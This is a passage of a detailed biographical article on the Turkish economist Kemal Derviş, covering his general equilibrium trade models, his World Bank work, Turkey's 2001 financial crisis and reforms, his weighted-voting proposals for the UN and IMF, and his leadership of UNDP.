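# Kemal Derviş: Economist, Turkish Minister and Head of the UN Development Programme

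## Economist at Princeton and the World Bank, 1968–2001

Kemal Derviş (1949–2023) was a Turkish economist who worked for more than two decades at the World Bank, took charge of Turkey's economy during the 2001 financial crisis and later headed the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). From 2009 he worked at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

The World Bank lends to the governments of poorer countries to fund projects such as roads and power stations and to support policy reform. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. UNDP is the UN's main development agency. It mostly gives advice and grants rather than loans, and its head is called the Administrator.

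Derviş took a first-class degree in economics at the London School of Economics in 1968, a master's there in 1970 and a doctorate at Princeton in 1973. His dissertation, whose title began with the word "Substitution", was a multi-sector planning model of the Turkish economy. Much of his work over the next ten years also concerned substitution. He taught at Middle East Technical University in Ankara until 1976, while also advising Bülent Ecevit, a social democratic politician, during and after Ecevit's time as prime minister. He then returned to Princeton to teach.

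### What prices add to a plan

Economists who worked on development plans in the 1950s relied on input-output models. In these models, x is the list of every sector's output, f is what final buyers (households, government, investors and foreigners) want, and A is a table of how much of each product goes into one unit of every other. Each sector has to supply both the other sectors and the final buyers, so x = Ax + f. Planners could solve for the output x that a target f required, then check whether the country had the factories, workers and imports to produce it.

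The weakness is that the numbers in A are fixed. Suppose a bus factory uses $30 of imported parts for every $100 of buses. In an input-output model, it uses $30 of parts whether they are cheap or expensive, and if the country can pay for only 90% of the parts, it gets 90% of the buses. Bell and Srinivasan, in *On the Uses and Abuses of Economy-Wide Models in Development Policy Analysis*, trace the progression from these models to linear programming, which lets the planner choose the best feasible plan, and then to general equilibrium models.

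A general equilibrium model is a model of a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. The modeller starts with a table of who paid whom in a base year and sets the parameters so that the model reproduces that year. The modeller then changes one thing, such as the amount of foreign borrowing, and a computer searches for new prices that bring supply and demand back into balance in every market. A simple method is to raise the price wherever demand exceeds supply, lower it wherever supply exceeds demand, and repeat. When imported parts become more expensive, a bus factory switches towards local ones, and wages and profits change too, which changes what people buy.

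Derviş set this out at book length with Jaime de Melo and Sherman Robinson in *General Equilibrium Models for Development Policy* (1982), which starts with input-output and linear programming and ends with the newer models, applied to particular countries. De Melo (2015), in *Modelling Developing Countries' Policies in General Equilibrium*, recalls that a group at Yale was working separately at the time, using similar mathematics to measure the efficiency costs of taxes. The World Bank group came from the planning literature, where prices played no part in allocating resources, and wanted to know how a poor country could adjust when oil prices jumped or foreign lenders pulled back.

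In the late 1970s, Turkey's central bank ran out of reserves and fell behind on payments to foreign banks and suppliers, and the government used administrative controls to limit imports. Output shrank in 1979 and 1980, and inflation passed 100%. In *The foreign exchange gap, growth and industrial strategy in Turkey*, Derviş and Robinson (1978) built a general equilibrium growth model of the country for 1973 to 1983, meant to capture how trade policy affects growth and the mix of industries over the medium run.

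Economists usually analysed such a shortage with "two-gap" models, which treat a lack of savings and a lack of foreign currency as two separate limits on growth. In *A General Equilibrium Analysis of Foreign Exchange Shortages in a Developing Economy* (1981, reprinted 2015), Derviş, de Melo and Robinson objected that these models assume fixed input coefficients and little room to expand exports. The models' pessimistic result follows from these assumptions, which make a shortage of foreign currency an almost absolute limit on growth.

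They instead cut the model economy's foreign borrowing and had the government either ration foreign currency or let its own currency fall. By de Melo's account, both involved large changes in relative prices and in who earned what, but rationing reduced GDP more. One reason is that a cheaper currency rewards exporters, while rationing gives them no new reason to earn dollars, because they must hand them over at the same official rate that licensed importers pay.

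Another set of simulations in de Melo's volume suggests one reason governments ration. The modellers worked out how each income group would fare under each policy, then let the groups "vote" under different rules. Devaluation won only under one person, one vote. When only the richest 5% counted, rationing in which import licences command a premium won. These were stylised economies, not Turkey, and the voting was a thought experiment, but the results are a useful warning that a country's elite may not prefer the policy that costs the country least.

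### Choosing between imports and home goods

Most of the work in these models gets done by one equation, the rule by which buyers divide their spending between imports and domestic goods:

M/D = [δ/(1−δ) × P_D/P_M]^σ

Here M is the quantity of imports, D the quantity of domestic goods, and P_M and P_D their prices. The share parameter δ reflects how much buyers favour imports to begin with. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily imports and domestic goods replace each other.

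Lofgren and Cicowiez (2018), in *Linking Armington and CET Elasticities of Substitution and Transformation to Price Elasticities*, cite the 1982 book for the rule and derive it. Buyers combine M and D into a composite good, Q = A[δM^(−ρ) + (1−δ)D^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), where A is now a scaling constant, and they want a given amount of Q at the lowest cost. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on imports adds as much to Q as the last dollar spent on domestic goods. Rearranging this condition gives the rule above, with σ = 1/(1+ρ).

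If δ = 0.5 and both prices start at 1, then δ/(1−δ) = 1 and buyers purchase equal quantities, so M/D = 1. A 20% rise in the import price lowers P_D/P_M to 1/1.2, or 0.833.

- If σ = 2, M/D becomes 0.833² = 0.69, a fall of about 31%.
- If σ = 0.5, M/D becomes √0.833 = 0.91, a fall of about 9%.
- If σ = 0, M/D doesn't move at all, and the planner is back with fixed coefficients.

A devaluation raises import prices in this way, since every dollar now costs more lira. If σ is 2, a fairly modest devaluation shifts a lot of demand to domestic producers. If σ is 0.5, import prices would have to rise by about 107% to get the same 31% cut, and a government might well decide that its voters wouldn't accept that. When import prices rise by 20%, spending on imports falls by about 17% relative to spending on home goods if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it rises by nearly 10%, because people cut back by less than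 the price went up.

Only the ratio of the two prices matters. If domestic prices rise by the same 20% as import prices, M/D returns to 1 and the devaluation has no lasting effect on it. Given Turkey's inflation, this was a real possibility.

The results therefore depend heavily on σ, but De Melo admits that, with few exceptions, the modellers took their elasticities "off the shelf" from other people's work and ran only quick checks on how much the choice mattered. Even borrowing an estimate properly takes some care. For example, a statistical study might find that, in a country that spends a fifth of its money on imports, a 1% rise in import prices cuts imports by 1.8% when total spending is held fixed. By the formula that Lofgren and Cicowiez give, the right σ is then 2, not 1.8.

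A deeper criticism concerns the assumption that imports and home goods are imperfect substitutes. Zhang (2008), in *The Armington General Equilibrium Model*, a staff paper from Australia's Productivity Commission, finds that the models behave oddly when σ is below 1, because a tariff on imports then fails to raise domestic production. Modellers therefore want a high σ. But the data group whole industries together, and foreign and domestic products are less alike in broader categories, which is a reason to use a low one. In a small two-country model that Zhang built, about 90% of the gains from trade came from exchanging goods the countries already made and only 10% from moving production to where it was most efficient, even at σ = 10, which is higher than most applied models use.

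That is a problem for anyone who wants advice on industrial strategy, which aims to move production. It matters less for the comparison between rationing and devaluation. The difference in lost GDP depends on borrowed elasticities and shouldn't be taken too literally, but the exporter's problem under rationing remains whatever the value of σ.

De Melo counted how often the method's name appeared in economics books and found a rise until around 1992, then a slow decline. He attributes the decline partly to better data on individual households and firms and partly to fatigue after "misuse and abuse" of the models.

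### Posts at the World Bank

It isn't clear whether Derviş joined the Bank in 1977 or 1978. The Economic Research Forum (ERF, 2014), a research network for the Middle East, gives 1977, as does the United Nations' *High-level Panel on System-wide Coherence*. The Turkish site Biyografya says he started in the Bank's research department in 1978, and the World Economic Forum's *Kemal Dervis* lists him on university faculties until that year. The university and Bank jobs may have overlapped. By November 1978 the Bank had a 160-page study of Turkey with his name on it.

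According to Biyografya, he ran the Bank's industrial strategy office from 1982 to 1986. In 1984 he and John Page published an article on industrial policy in developing countries. He then led the economists who covered Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and after the fall of the Berlin Wall he became director for Central Europe, where formerly communist countries were becoming market economies.

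His best-documented work as a manager is the reconstruction of Bosnia and Herzegovina after the war of 1992–1995. The biographies differ on which job he held at the time. The United Nations places the work in his time as Central Europe director, while ERF places it in his next post, as vice-president for the Middle East and North Africa from 1996. Both could be right, since *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Kreimer, Muscat and colleagues, 2000), a review by the Bank's evaluation department, dates the planning to 1995 and most of the lending to 1996.

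Bosnia couldn't borrow from the Bank at first. It had inherited a share of Yugoslavia's debts, was more than $400 million behind on payments by the time of the Dayton peace agreement in late 1995, and could not join the Bank without a plan to clear the arrears. Bank staff started work anyway. They first met Bosnian officials in January 1995, ten months before the ceasefire, in Warsaw because Bosnia was too dangerous. By late summer they estimated that the most urgent repairs would cost $5 billion. Donors pledged more than $600 million at a conference in Brussels that December and another $1.23 billion at a second conference about four months later.

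The Bank's first contribution was a $150 million trust fund drawn from its surplus. It lent $125 million of this on the soft terms offered by the International Development Association (IDA), its lending arm for the poorest countries, and gave the other $25 million as grants. To clear the arrears, the Bank replaced the old debt with three new loans totalling $650 million, repayable over 30 years with a five-year grace period. It forgave none of the debt, but Bosnia became a member in 1996 and could borrow from IDA.

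The trust fund and IDA together paid for sixteen emergency projects that year, worth about $358 million. The $35 million transport project covered some 180 kilometres of roads and tunnels and 21 bridges. Other projects bought livestock for farmers, repaired heating in Sarajevo, cleared mines and made small loans to war widows and demobilised soldiers. The largest item was a $90 million credit to support the government's budget and help it pay for imports.

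Kreimer and colleagues judged the projects very successful on the whole. The money was paid out quickly, and in the pilot for the small-loans scheme each 1,350 German marks lent created or sustained one job. Reviewers were less positive about the budget credit. They found its goals too ambitious for such new institutions, and some of the money went into loans to enterprises outside the budget, which the Bank might have prevented by paying in two instalments. Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country, also benefited less at first than the Bosniak-Croat federation.

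In this assessment the Bank was evaluating its own work, though the evaluators did interview Bosnian officials, other donors and charities. A later review, the World Bank's *Bosnia and Herzegovina Country Assistance Evaluation*, also called the reconstruction "largely successful", and counted over $5 billion in donor commitments for 1996–99. Derviş's personal share of the credit is harder to determine, because 60 donors took part and Kreimer and colleagues credit the Dutch government's representative on the Bank's board, the Bank's president and a committed staff.

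In 2000 Derviş became vice-president for poverty reduction and economic management. He also handled the Bank's coordination with the IMF, the UN and the World Trade Organization, which was useful preparation for his next two jobs. Scoop's *Turk Chosen To Head UN Development Agenda*, a 2005 report on his nomination to UNDP, credits him with a pivotal part in developing Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers, national plans for growth that governments draw up themselves in consultation with civil society groups and donors. He left the vice-presidency after about a year, in March 2001, to become economy minister in Ecevit's government.

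## Turkey's economy minister in the 2001 crisis

Derviş took office on 13 March 2001, less than three weeks after Turkey's currency collapsed. The collapse grew out of a plan to reduce inflation, which had averaged more than 75% a year in the 1990s.

### How the peg failed

In December 1999 Ecevit's coalition government began a programme of budget cuts, privatisation and pension reform, backed by a $4 billion IMF loan spread over three years. It also adopted a crawling peg, an exchange rate that the government lets fall at a pace announced in advance. If lenders knew what a dollar would cost in six months, they would not have to charge for the risk of a sudden fall in the lira, so interest rates would drop and the government would pay less on its debts.

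Interest rates fell faster than inflation, and Turks borrowed and spent. Domestic prices rose faster than the lira fell, which made imports cheap relative to Turkish goods. The devaluations that Derviş had once modelled have the opposite effect. World oil prices also rose by 60%. In 2000 the current account, the balance of a country's trade and other current payments with the rest of the world, went from near zero to a deficit of almost 5% of national income. Bredenkamp, Josefsson and Lindgren's *Turkey's Renaissance*, an account from inside the IMF, reports that the Fund urged budget cuts but the government hesitated because it didn't want to stall the recovery.

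The peg also created a tempting trade for banks. For example, a bank could borrow $100 million abroad when a dollar cost 0.7 million lira, change it into 70 trillion lira and buy Turkish government bonds paying 40% a year. If the foreign lender charged 10% and the dollar rose 15% against the lira over the year, as the government had announced, the bank would owe about 89 trillion lira at the end of the year. Its bonds would have grown to 98 trillion, leaving a profit of about 9 trillion.

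If the government abandons the peg just after the bank has bought the bonds, and a dollar rises to 1 million lira, the bank's debt grows from 70 to 100 trillion lira, while the bonds are still worth at most 70 trillion. The bank is then insolvent unless its owners have put in 30 trillion lira of their own.

The state banks were also weak because politicians had for years made them lend cheaply to favoured voters without covering the losses. The banks recorded these "duty losses" as money the government owed them, but the claims brought in no cash, so they had to borrow from other banks, often overnight. By the end of 2000 they had $19 billion in duty losses and $22 billion in short-term debt.

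In November 2000, after weeks of press stories about corruption in private banks, rumours spread that one bank with large overnight debts could not renew them. Investors rushed to swap lira for dollars. When the central bank sells dollars, it keeps the lira it receives, which leaves less lira in the money market and raises overnight interest rates for the banks that most need to borrow. The IMF added $7.5 billion in December and the peg survived.

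At a meeting on 19 February 2001, President Ahmet Necdet Sezer pressed Prime Minister Ecevit to remove allegedly corrupt people from his government. Ecevit walked out and announced a crisis at the top of the state. For three days the central bank defended the lira while the overnight interest rate climbed to 4,500% a year, or about 12% for a single night. The two largest state banks lost $2.5 billion that week, about 2% of national income, while some private banks with cash to lend made windfall profits. On 22 February the authorities let the lira float, and it immediately fell by about 40%.

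Economists disagree about how much of this was the IMF's fault. Akyüz and Boratav, in *The Making of the Turkish Financial Crisis*, accept that Turkey urgently needed to stabilise its economy, but blame the crisis largely on serious flaws in the programme's design and in the response once trouble began. Bredenkamp and colleagues put more weight on politics and delayed reforms, but concede one important flaw in the programme, its assumption that Turkey could repair its weak banks gradually. Relying on gradual repair was risky while the currency peg made dollar borrowing look safe.

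### The 2001 programme

Stanley Fischer, then the IMF's second-in-command, suggested to Ecevit that he invite Derviş home. Derviş's team drew up a programme called "Transition to a Strong Economy", which began with the banks.

The government gave the state banks $19 billion of its own notes. The notes paid market rates and the banks could sell them, so the banks were able to pay off their overnight loans and close the gap between their dollar debts and dollar assets. Another $2.9 billion lifted the two largest, Ziraat and Halk, above the minimum capital ratio of 8%.

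With money alone, ministers could have run up the same losses again, so the government cut the banks' ties with the ministries (Ziraat had answered to the minister of agriculture) and put both banks under a single professional board. In less than two years the banks closed 829 branches, a third of the total, and cut 30,000 jobs, half their staff. Vural Akışık, the veteran banker who led the work for a nominal $1,600 a month, told the finance magazine Institutional Investor that people still called to ask why he wasn't making farm loans in the fertiliser season.

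Private banks had to raise new capital from their owners, many of whom were personally liable for losses on loans to their own companies. The banks raised about $1.1 billion, and the state took over six that couldn't raise enough. Investors still suspected the remaining banks of hiding bad loans, so in June 2002 the bank regulator began a two-month check of their books. Each bank's auditors certified the figures, a second set of auditors checked them, and the regulator's examiners approved them.

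A bank that was short of capital could ask for public money, but its owners had to match the sum, pledge shares as collateral and accept at least one government appointee on the board. No private bank took the offer. Owners preferred to use their own money, except at Pamukbank, where they couldn't raise the $2 billion they needed and lost the bank. The checks missed one major fraud. In 2003 examiners discovered that İmar Bank, a small family-owned bank, held ten times the deposits it had reported.

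The rest of the programme covered much of the economy:

- **Central bank.** A 2001 law made stable prices its sole objective and banned it from lending directly to the government, which could no longer cover deficits by having it print money.
- **Budget.** The government closed most of the funds through which ministries spent outside the budget, and held down public-sector pay. A 2002 law put all central government borrowing and guarantees under common rules.
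- **Energy and telecoms.** An energy regulator followed in 2001, and the government promised to speed up privatisation in electricity, gas and telecoms.
- **Farming.** Direct payments to farmers replaced much of the old price support. A guaranteed wheat price pays ten times as much to a farmer who sells ten times as much wheat, and Derviş complained that the system mainly benefited rich farmers.

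The IMF raised its credit line to Turkey from about $11 billion to $19 billion in May 2001, and the World Bank sharply increased its lending. After the September 11 attacks worsened Turkey's outlook for exports and tourism, the IMF agreed in November to help cover another $10 billion gap, the third bailout in twelve months.

### The primary surplus

Rescuing the banks turned hidden losses into open public debt, which passed 100% of national income in 2001. Lenders wanted to know whether this debt would keep growing faster than the economy. In response, the programme required the government to run a large primary surplus, an excess of revenue over non-interest spending.

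Let d be the debt as a share of output, r the interest rate after inflation and g the growth rate of the economy. Over a year, interest multiplies the debt by (1+r) and growth multiplies output by (1+g). With no surplus, the ratio would become d(1+r)/(1+g). To bring it back to d, the government needs a primary surplus, as a share of output, of

p = d(1+r)/(1+g) − d = d(r−g)/(1+g)

If debt is 80% of output, real interest is 12% and growth is 4%, the primary surplus (the budget balance before interest payments) needed to keep debt steady relative to output is 0.80 × 0.08/1.04, or about 6.2% of output. Turkey's target for 2002 was 6.5%.

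The required surplus depends heavily on what investors believe. If they lose confidence and demand 20% real interest, the surplus must rise to 12.3% of output, which few elected governments could sustain. If real interest falls to 8% and growth reaches 6%, a surplus of 1.5% is enough. Derviş made this the core of his reply to businessmen who wanted looser budgets. He told Institutional Investor that changing expectations about the debt was the most important thing economic policy could do. But spending cuts risked reducing growth, which would also raise the required surplus.

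He also said the debt ratio would fall by 10 percentage points a year. In the example above, a surplus of 6.5% lowers it by only about a third of a point. The rest had to come from faster growth, lower interest rates or a stronger lira, which reduces the lira value of dollar debts. Derviş expected the lira to recover some of its value, and it did. Bredenkamp and colleagues credit both the budget and the stronger currency for cutting the debt burden by almost half over the next six years.

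### Fifteen laws and three parties

Derviş belonged to no party and, as state minister in charge of the Treasury, had no full ministry of his own. He served in a coalition of Ecevit's Democratic Left Party, the centre-right Motherland Party and the ultranationalist Nationalist Action Party (MHP), each of which ran its own ministries. Motherland controlled privatisation, while the MHP controlled telecoms and agriculture and feared that subsidy cuts would lose it rural votes.

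Derviş had credibility with Turkey's potential lenders. The government had squandered its own, according to Euromoney's *Uneasy lies the head*. He also had the backing of the IMF, which paid in instalments.

The IMF wanted Türk Telekom, the state telephone company, to have an independent board before privatisation. Enis Öksüz, the minister responsible and a member of the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), tried to fill the board with party colleagues. Derviş and the IMF objected, but the MHP refused to back down. The IMF then postponed the meeting at which it was due to release money. Öksüz had to resign, though the compromise board still included MHP officials, alongside retired generals.

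By the end of the year Derviş had seen 15 laws through parliament, on subjects including the central bank and sugar. This took longer than the "15 laws in 15 days" that newspapers had talked of in March.

Derviş later gave his own account of the crisis in a chapter of the World Bank volume *Development Challenges in the 1990s*. In the volume's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, Besley identifies his boldest claim as the idea that a crisis is the time to push for fundamental reform. Derviş also held that reform needs an effective coalition behind it, and described how hard it was to convince trade unions and private investors that the new policies would last. He recalled standing up to the IMF at the height of the crisis, and said that a minister's job gets harder when the Fund and the World Bank are seen mainly as agents of the rich G7 countries. Besley sees a tension in the argument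 about timing, because reform does the most good before a crisis but is also hardest to pass then.

On 28 November 2001, with the public impatient, Derviş faced a censure motion from an Islamist opposition party and apologised to parliament. He said he had underestimated the hidden debts and the trouble in the banks, and had been wrong to promise a recovery by the autumn. He also regretted remarks that people could have taken as political, which was sensible because his coalition partners might soon face him in an election. Parliament voted 223 to 103 against debating the motion. Ecevit also had doubts, and Central Banking's *Turk PM says IMF reforms cut too much state power* quotes him as putting a return to growth first.

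Derviş didn't expect Turkish coalitions to become more stable. He compared the country with Italy, which had grown rich under a string of short-lived governments because, he thought, non-political managers ran much of its economy. He believed an independent central bank and bank regulator would play the same role in Turkey.

### Results and credit

Output fell by 5.7% in 2001, according to Yeni Şafak's *Strife at top led to 2001 economic crisis in Turkey*; Institutional Investor's early figure was 8.5%. Industrial production was rising again by the end of that year, and growth averaged 7–8% between 2002 and 2004. Inflation fell from 67% in 2001 to single digits in 2004. The bank rescue cost about $47 billion, a third of Turkey's national income, although some of that was later recovered, including through a $2 billion special dividend from Ziraat.

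Jobs were the weak point. Unemployment rose from 6.5% in 2000 to 8.5% in 2001 and 10.3% in 2002, even though output was growing by then. The World Bank (2006), in an evaluation of its own work in Turkey, found that employment grew very slowly and that only half the working-age population had a job. It also found that the government had protected social spending during the budget cuts. A shopkeeper in Istanbul's covered bazaar voiced a common complaint when he told Institutional Investor that Derviş "only knows the banks' problems".

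Much of the programme came from people other than Derviş. An IMF team reached Ankara on 24 February, before he took office, and by late March it had agreed almost all of the banking plan with Turkish officials. The law creating an independent bank regulator dated from 1999. According to the World Bank, the government often based its reforms on proposals the Bank had been making for years, including those on farming, energy and state-owned companies.

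Derviş has a stronger claim to credit for carrying out the reforms. In 2000 the same coalition, also with IMF backing, had fallen behind on similar promises. Bredenkamp and colleagues say that the bank clean-up sped up once the new team took over, though they name the central bank governor, the head of the Treasury and the bank regulator's chairman as well as Derviş. They were also praising people who had carried out the IMF's advice. Because the new team arrived with the crisis, nobody can say for certain how much a different minister would have achieved under the same pressure.

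The IMF's money gave Turkey time and may have prevented a default. It can't fully explain Turkey's recovery, because the Fund had committed more than $11 billion before February 2001 and the lira's peg collapsed anyway.

The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the November 2002 election, has a good claim to credit for the later results, but it was continuing an existing policy. TEPAV, an Ankara think tank, says that the party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, adopted the previous government's package, and even SETA, a think tank close to the party, describes the AKP as inheriting the framework set up under Derviş. According to Yurukoglu (2024), in *Turkey's Economic Odyssey Since 2000*, the party at first meant to end the IMF programme, then realised that it would benefit from continuing it. The AKP had a large majority, the first in over a decade, and its timing was lucky, as by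 2005 private money was flowing into developing countries at almost two and a half times the rate of the 1990s.

The kind of growth that followed is some evidence that the reforms worked. Between 2002 and 2006 income per head grew by almost 6% a year, and about half of that came from higher productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. Private investment rose from 12% of output to about 22%. A boom based only on foreign money would probably have raised consumption more and productivity less. But part of the gain came from people leaving farms for better-paid work, which might have happened without the reforms, and five good years could be the upswing of another Turkish boom and bust.

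### What remains of the reforms

Some of the reforms didn't take hold even in the good years. Güven (2008), in *Post-Washington Consensus in Action*, compared six areas and found that change lasted best where strong international norms already supported it, regardless of what the IMF and World Bank advised. Bank capital rules are one example. Pensions had no such standard, and the pension deficit kept growing. Yurukoglu, a former World Bank economist, adds that the programme left out tax reform, so Turkey kept relying on heavy indirect taxes that made its firms less competitive.

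Growth slowed from about 2007, before the global financial crisis reached Turkey, and income per head rose by little more than 3% a year over 2007–2014. In the same period the AKP exempted more and more purchases from the public procurement law, which the coalition had passed to limit corruption. The prospect of EU membership, which had been a strong reason to keep reforming, also faded. Özel (2015), in *Reverting Structural Reforms in Turkey*, described some of the post-2001 reforms as short-lived.

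Derviş had designed his institutions to survive weak governments, but a strong government later threatened them. In 2018 Turkey moved to a presidential system that, in Yurukoglu's view, left one man in control of economic policy. The central bank kept changing governors and cut interest rates at the president's urging while prices were rising. Official inflation reached 85% in October 2022, higher than in 2001.

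The bank reforms have lasted better. In *With or without the IMF*, Kırcal Şahin summarises a 2023 event in Derviş's memory, where the economist Selva Demiralp said the reforms had left Turkey with healthier banks and were still reducing the risk of a financial crisis. She thought the government's new plan to return to orthodox policy offered fewer specific solutions and less accountability than the 2001 programme.

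## Parliament and the UN Development Programme, 2002–2009

Derviş resigned from the cabinet on 10 August 2002, after 17 months as minister. Ecevit was ill by then, and rumours that his deputy Hüsamettin Özkan was plotting to replace him had forced Özkan out, along with nearly half of the party's members of parliament. Özkan, the former foreign minister İsmail Cem and Derviş planned a social democratic party, the New Turkey Party, but Derviş changed his mind and joined the older Republican People's Party (CHP). In the election on 3 November, the New Turkey Party won 1.2% of the vote, while Derviş entered parliament as a member of the main opposition.

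Parliament sent him to Brussels to represent the opposition at the Convention on the Future of Europe, which was drafting a constitution for the European Union. Delegates argued about how much power countries should give to common institutions and how to count each country's votes. He addressed the same questions on a global scale in a book, which he wrote mostly on weekends and between parliamentary sessions, working with Ceren Özer, a researcher at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank.

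### Why global institutions lacked consent

In *A Better Globalization* (2005), Derviş argued that markets and threats now crossed borders but democratic consent did not. People from São Paulo to Seoul saw the IMF as a tool of rich countries. During South Korea's crisis in 1997, a television station ran a programme about "IMF orphans", children whose parents had abandoned them or killed themselves. Governments also blamed the Fund for policies they had agreed to. Derviş had negotiated on both sides of such agreements, and he thought an economic programme that citizens regard as foreign will fail, however well economists design it.

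Derviş had a similar complaint about the G7, whose finance ministers had appointed themselves to run the world economy, and about the UN Security Council, where five countries (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto decisions because of their standing in 1945. He admired looser networks, such as the campaign that led 120 states to sign a treaty against landmines in 1997, but didn't think a network could stop a war or make the IMF legitimate.

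### Counting votes

Derviş wanted a voting system that respected the equal worth of people, the sovereignty of states and the fact that some states have far more money and soldiers than others. For the Security Council he proposed this formula:

W = a₁P + a₂Y + a₃B + a₄M

W is a country's share of the votes, P its share of world population, Y its share of world GDP, B its share of contributions to global public goods, and M its share of military capability. A global public good benefits all countries, whether or not they helped provide it. The book uses UN budget contributions and military spending as rough measures of B and M, and gives each of the four factors a weight of one quarter. India had 16.9% of the population, 1.5% of GDP, 0.4% of the contributions and 1.8% of the military spending, so it would get 5.2% of the votes.

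The European Union would have 26.0% of the votes, the United States 23.2%, Japan 10.9%, China 7.5% and Russia 1.6%. These five and India would hold permanent seats. Regional groups would elect eight more members, who would cast their region's votes. Military intervention would need four-fifths of the votes, so the United States or the EU could block it alone. Sanctions would need three-fifths, which the United States, the EU and Japan could just reach. Under these rules, Russia and China, with 9.1% between them, could not have blocked intervention in Kosovo.

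Counting military spending rewards countries for arming themselves. Derviş admitted this, but thought a council that ignored military power would not work, and hoped that a measure of peacekeeping capacity could eventually replace military spending in the formula. The formula also gives no weight to statehood itself. Tuvalu's share rounds to zero, and its sovereignty would count only through its place in a regional group.

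A second body, an Economic and Social Security Council, would not take military strength into account. It would set broad strategy for the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization and choose their heads through open searches, but would not manage them day to day. The Center for Global Development later credited him with anticipating a similar proposal from a UN commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

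He returned to the subject in 2019 with Brahima Coulibaly, in Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75*. The IMF already weights votes by giving each member the same number of basic votes, plus votes based on its quota, the money it subscribes. The quota formula gives 50% of the weight to GDP, 30% to openness (payments to and from other countries), 15% to how much those flows vary and 5% to reserves. The IMF's governors can depart from the result, and China's actual quota of 6.4% was about half of what the formula implied. Derviş and Coulibaly wanted to add population to the formula with a modest weight and end the governors' power to depart from it. They rejected one country, one vote because it gives Vanuatu the same say as India.

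An invented example shows how much the outcome of a vote depends on the weights. Country A has 70% of the people and 20% of the output, B has 20% of the people and 70% of the output, and C has 10% of each. A country's vote is a weighted average of its population share, its output share and the one-third share each country gets for being a state. A and C want sanctions, B opposes them, and the decision needs 60%.

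| Weights: statehood / population / output | A | B | C | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7%, passes |
| One third each | 41.1% | 41.1% | 17.8% | 58.9%, fails |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 52.7% | 32.7% | 14.7% | 67.3%, passes |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 14.7% | 47.3%, fails |

A country's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its influence. With weights of one third each, C has almost 18% of the votes but can never change a result, because a proposal passes if and only if A and B both support it. When population counts for 60%, C has fewer votes but more influence, because A needs only one partner to pass a proposal.

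### The consent of the losers

The main objection is that the countries that would lose power have to agree. *Chapter XVIII* of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members to ratify an amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia, one of the five, would have to give up its veto in exchange for 1.6% of the votes.

Derviş suggested letting the five permanent members keep their vetoes for perhaps a decade and share an extra 10% of the votes for about twenty years. That would raise Russia's share to 3.4% at first, still a poor exchange for its veto. He also argued that the five needed a council whose decisions other countries would respect, and that no reasonable panel of experts would expect Britain and France to still have their vetoes in 2020, though both still have them. The Center for Global Development's *Mission Impossible at the United Nations?*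 (2007) quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who recommended weighted voting as the remedy for a weak council but said the idea was making no progress.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Derviş and Ocampo proposed a simpler rule in *Will Ukraine's Tragedy Spur UN Security Council Reform?* (2022), which would let two-thirds of countries, representing two-thirds of the world's people, override a veto. They conceded that Russia and probably China would veto the change, and perhaps the three democracies with vetoes would too, but thought the United States would gain goodwill by proposing it.

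The IMF's experience suggests that weighted voting doesn't remove the problem. A new quota formula needs 85% of the votes, which, according to Boston University (2025), gives the United States and Europe an effective veto. Emerging and developing economies produce 60% of world output but have 40% of the votes. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* dates the last realignment to 2010. In principles published in April (IMF, 2026), members agreed to work on a new formula but also to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

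### Lending before a crisis

Derviş's plan for indebted middle-income countries needed money but not a new UN Charter. Public debt in emerging markets had risen from about 30% of GDP in the late 1960s to about 70% by the end of the 1990s. Derviş saw this as the trap Turkey had faced in 2001, when heavy debt and high interest rates made each other worse. He also thought it widened inequality, because people with financial wealth collect the interest and can move their money abroad in a crisis. As minister, he had considered a windfall tax on people who gained from the lira's collapse, but dropped the idea because he feared it would speed up capital flight.

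In 1999 the IMF created a credit line for countries with healthy economies that might be hit by a crisis spreading from their neighbours. No country ever used it, and it lapsed in 2003. Governments worried that applying would make them look weak, and that losing the IMF's approval later could start a panic.

Derviş proposed a Stability and Growth Facility for countries with heavy debts and reasonable policies, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey. It would lend $20–40 billion a year for about a decade at close to the rate large banks charged each other, and borrowers would have eight to ten years to repay. Turkey, for example, might aim to reduce its debt from 70% of GDP in 2003 to 50% in 2010. Lowering the interest rate by two percentage points on the first $20 billion would cost $400 million a year, and this might peak at $3–4 billion a year as the loans accumulated.

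Kenneth Rogoff, a former research director of the IMF, argued in 2004 that private capital markets had made this sort of lending redundant. Derviş replied that private lenders would not offer it. The supply of private money often depends on conditions in rich countries, not on how well a borrower is run. This is a fair answer, but his plan would only partly fix the faults of the old credit line. Easier entry conditions would make applying less risky, but a country would still need the IMF to certify its policies, and investors would still notice if it lost that certification.

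### Running UNDP

The UN General Assembly unanimously confirmed Derviş as Administrator of UNDP on 5 May 2005, and he started on 15 August. The job made him the third-highest official in the UN. UNDP worked in about 166 countries and handled more than $4 billion a year, much of which donors had reserved for particular projects.

He also chaired the group of UN agencies that work on development. These agencies competed for the same donors' money, and a poor country's health or farming ministry might have to deal with several of them, each with its own plans and paperwork. In 2006 Secretary-General Kofi Annan put Derviş on a panel to address these problems. Its report, *Delivering as One*, proposed that the agencies in each country share one leader, one programme, one budget and, where practical, one office. Eight countries volunteered to try this arrangement.

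Derviş had limited means of making this happen because the other agencies had their own boards and funders, and UNDP competed for money with the agencies it was meant to coordinate. The Center for Global Development warned in 2007 that without louder support from charities and civil society he could end up "mostly a prisoner of the UN system".

### Climate change and its losers

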